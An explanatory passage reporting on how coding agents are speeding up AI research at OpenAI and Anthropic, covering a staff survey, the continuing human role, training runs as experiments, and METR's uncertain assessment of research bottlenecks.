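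OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people, which suggests they would miss a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their colleagues. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, as use of the agents grew and more computing power became available. OpenAI expects computing power could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks disappear.

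Research at Anthropic and OpenAI is not a closed system, because people still propose ideas and judge the results. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. At OpenAI, people came up with most of the main ideas behind the latest models, although some researchers developed ideas together with an agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The models also start from an enormous amount of human text.

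But much of the research consists of training runs on data the company already has. If the data, the program and any random numbers are fixed, such a run adds no facts from outside. It is a computation so long that researchers have to treat it like an experiment. A company could therefore keep improving its models for some time with few facts from outside, though neither study tested what would happen without people or fresh data.

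METR saw no evidence that a lack of better algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up could help others go faster.
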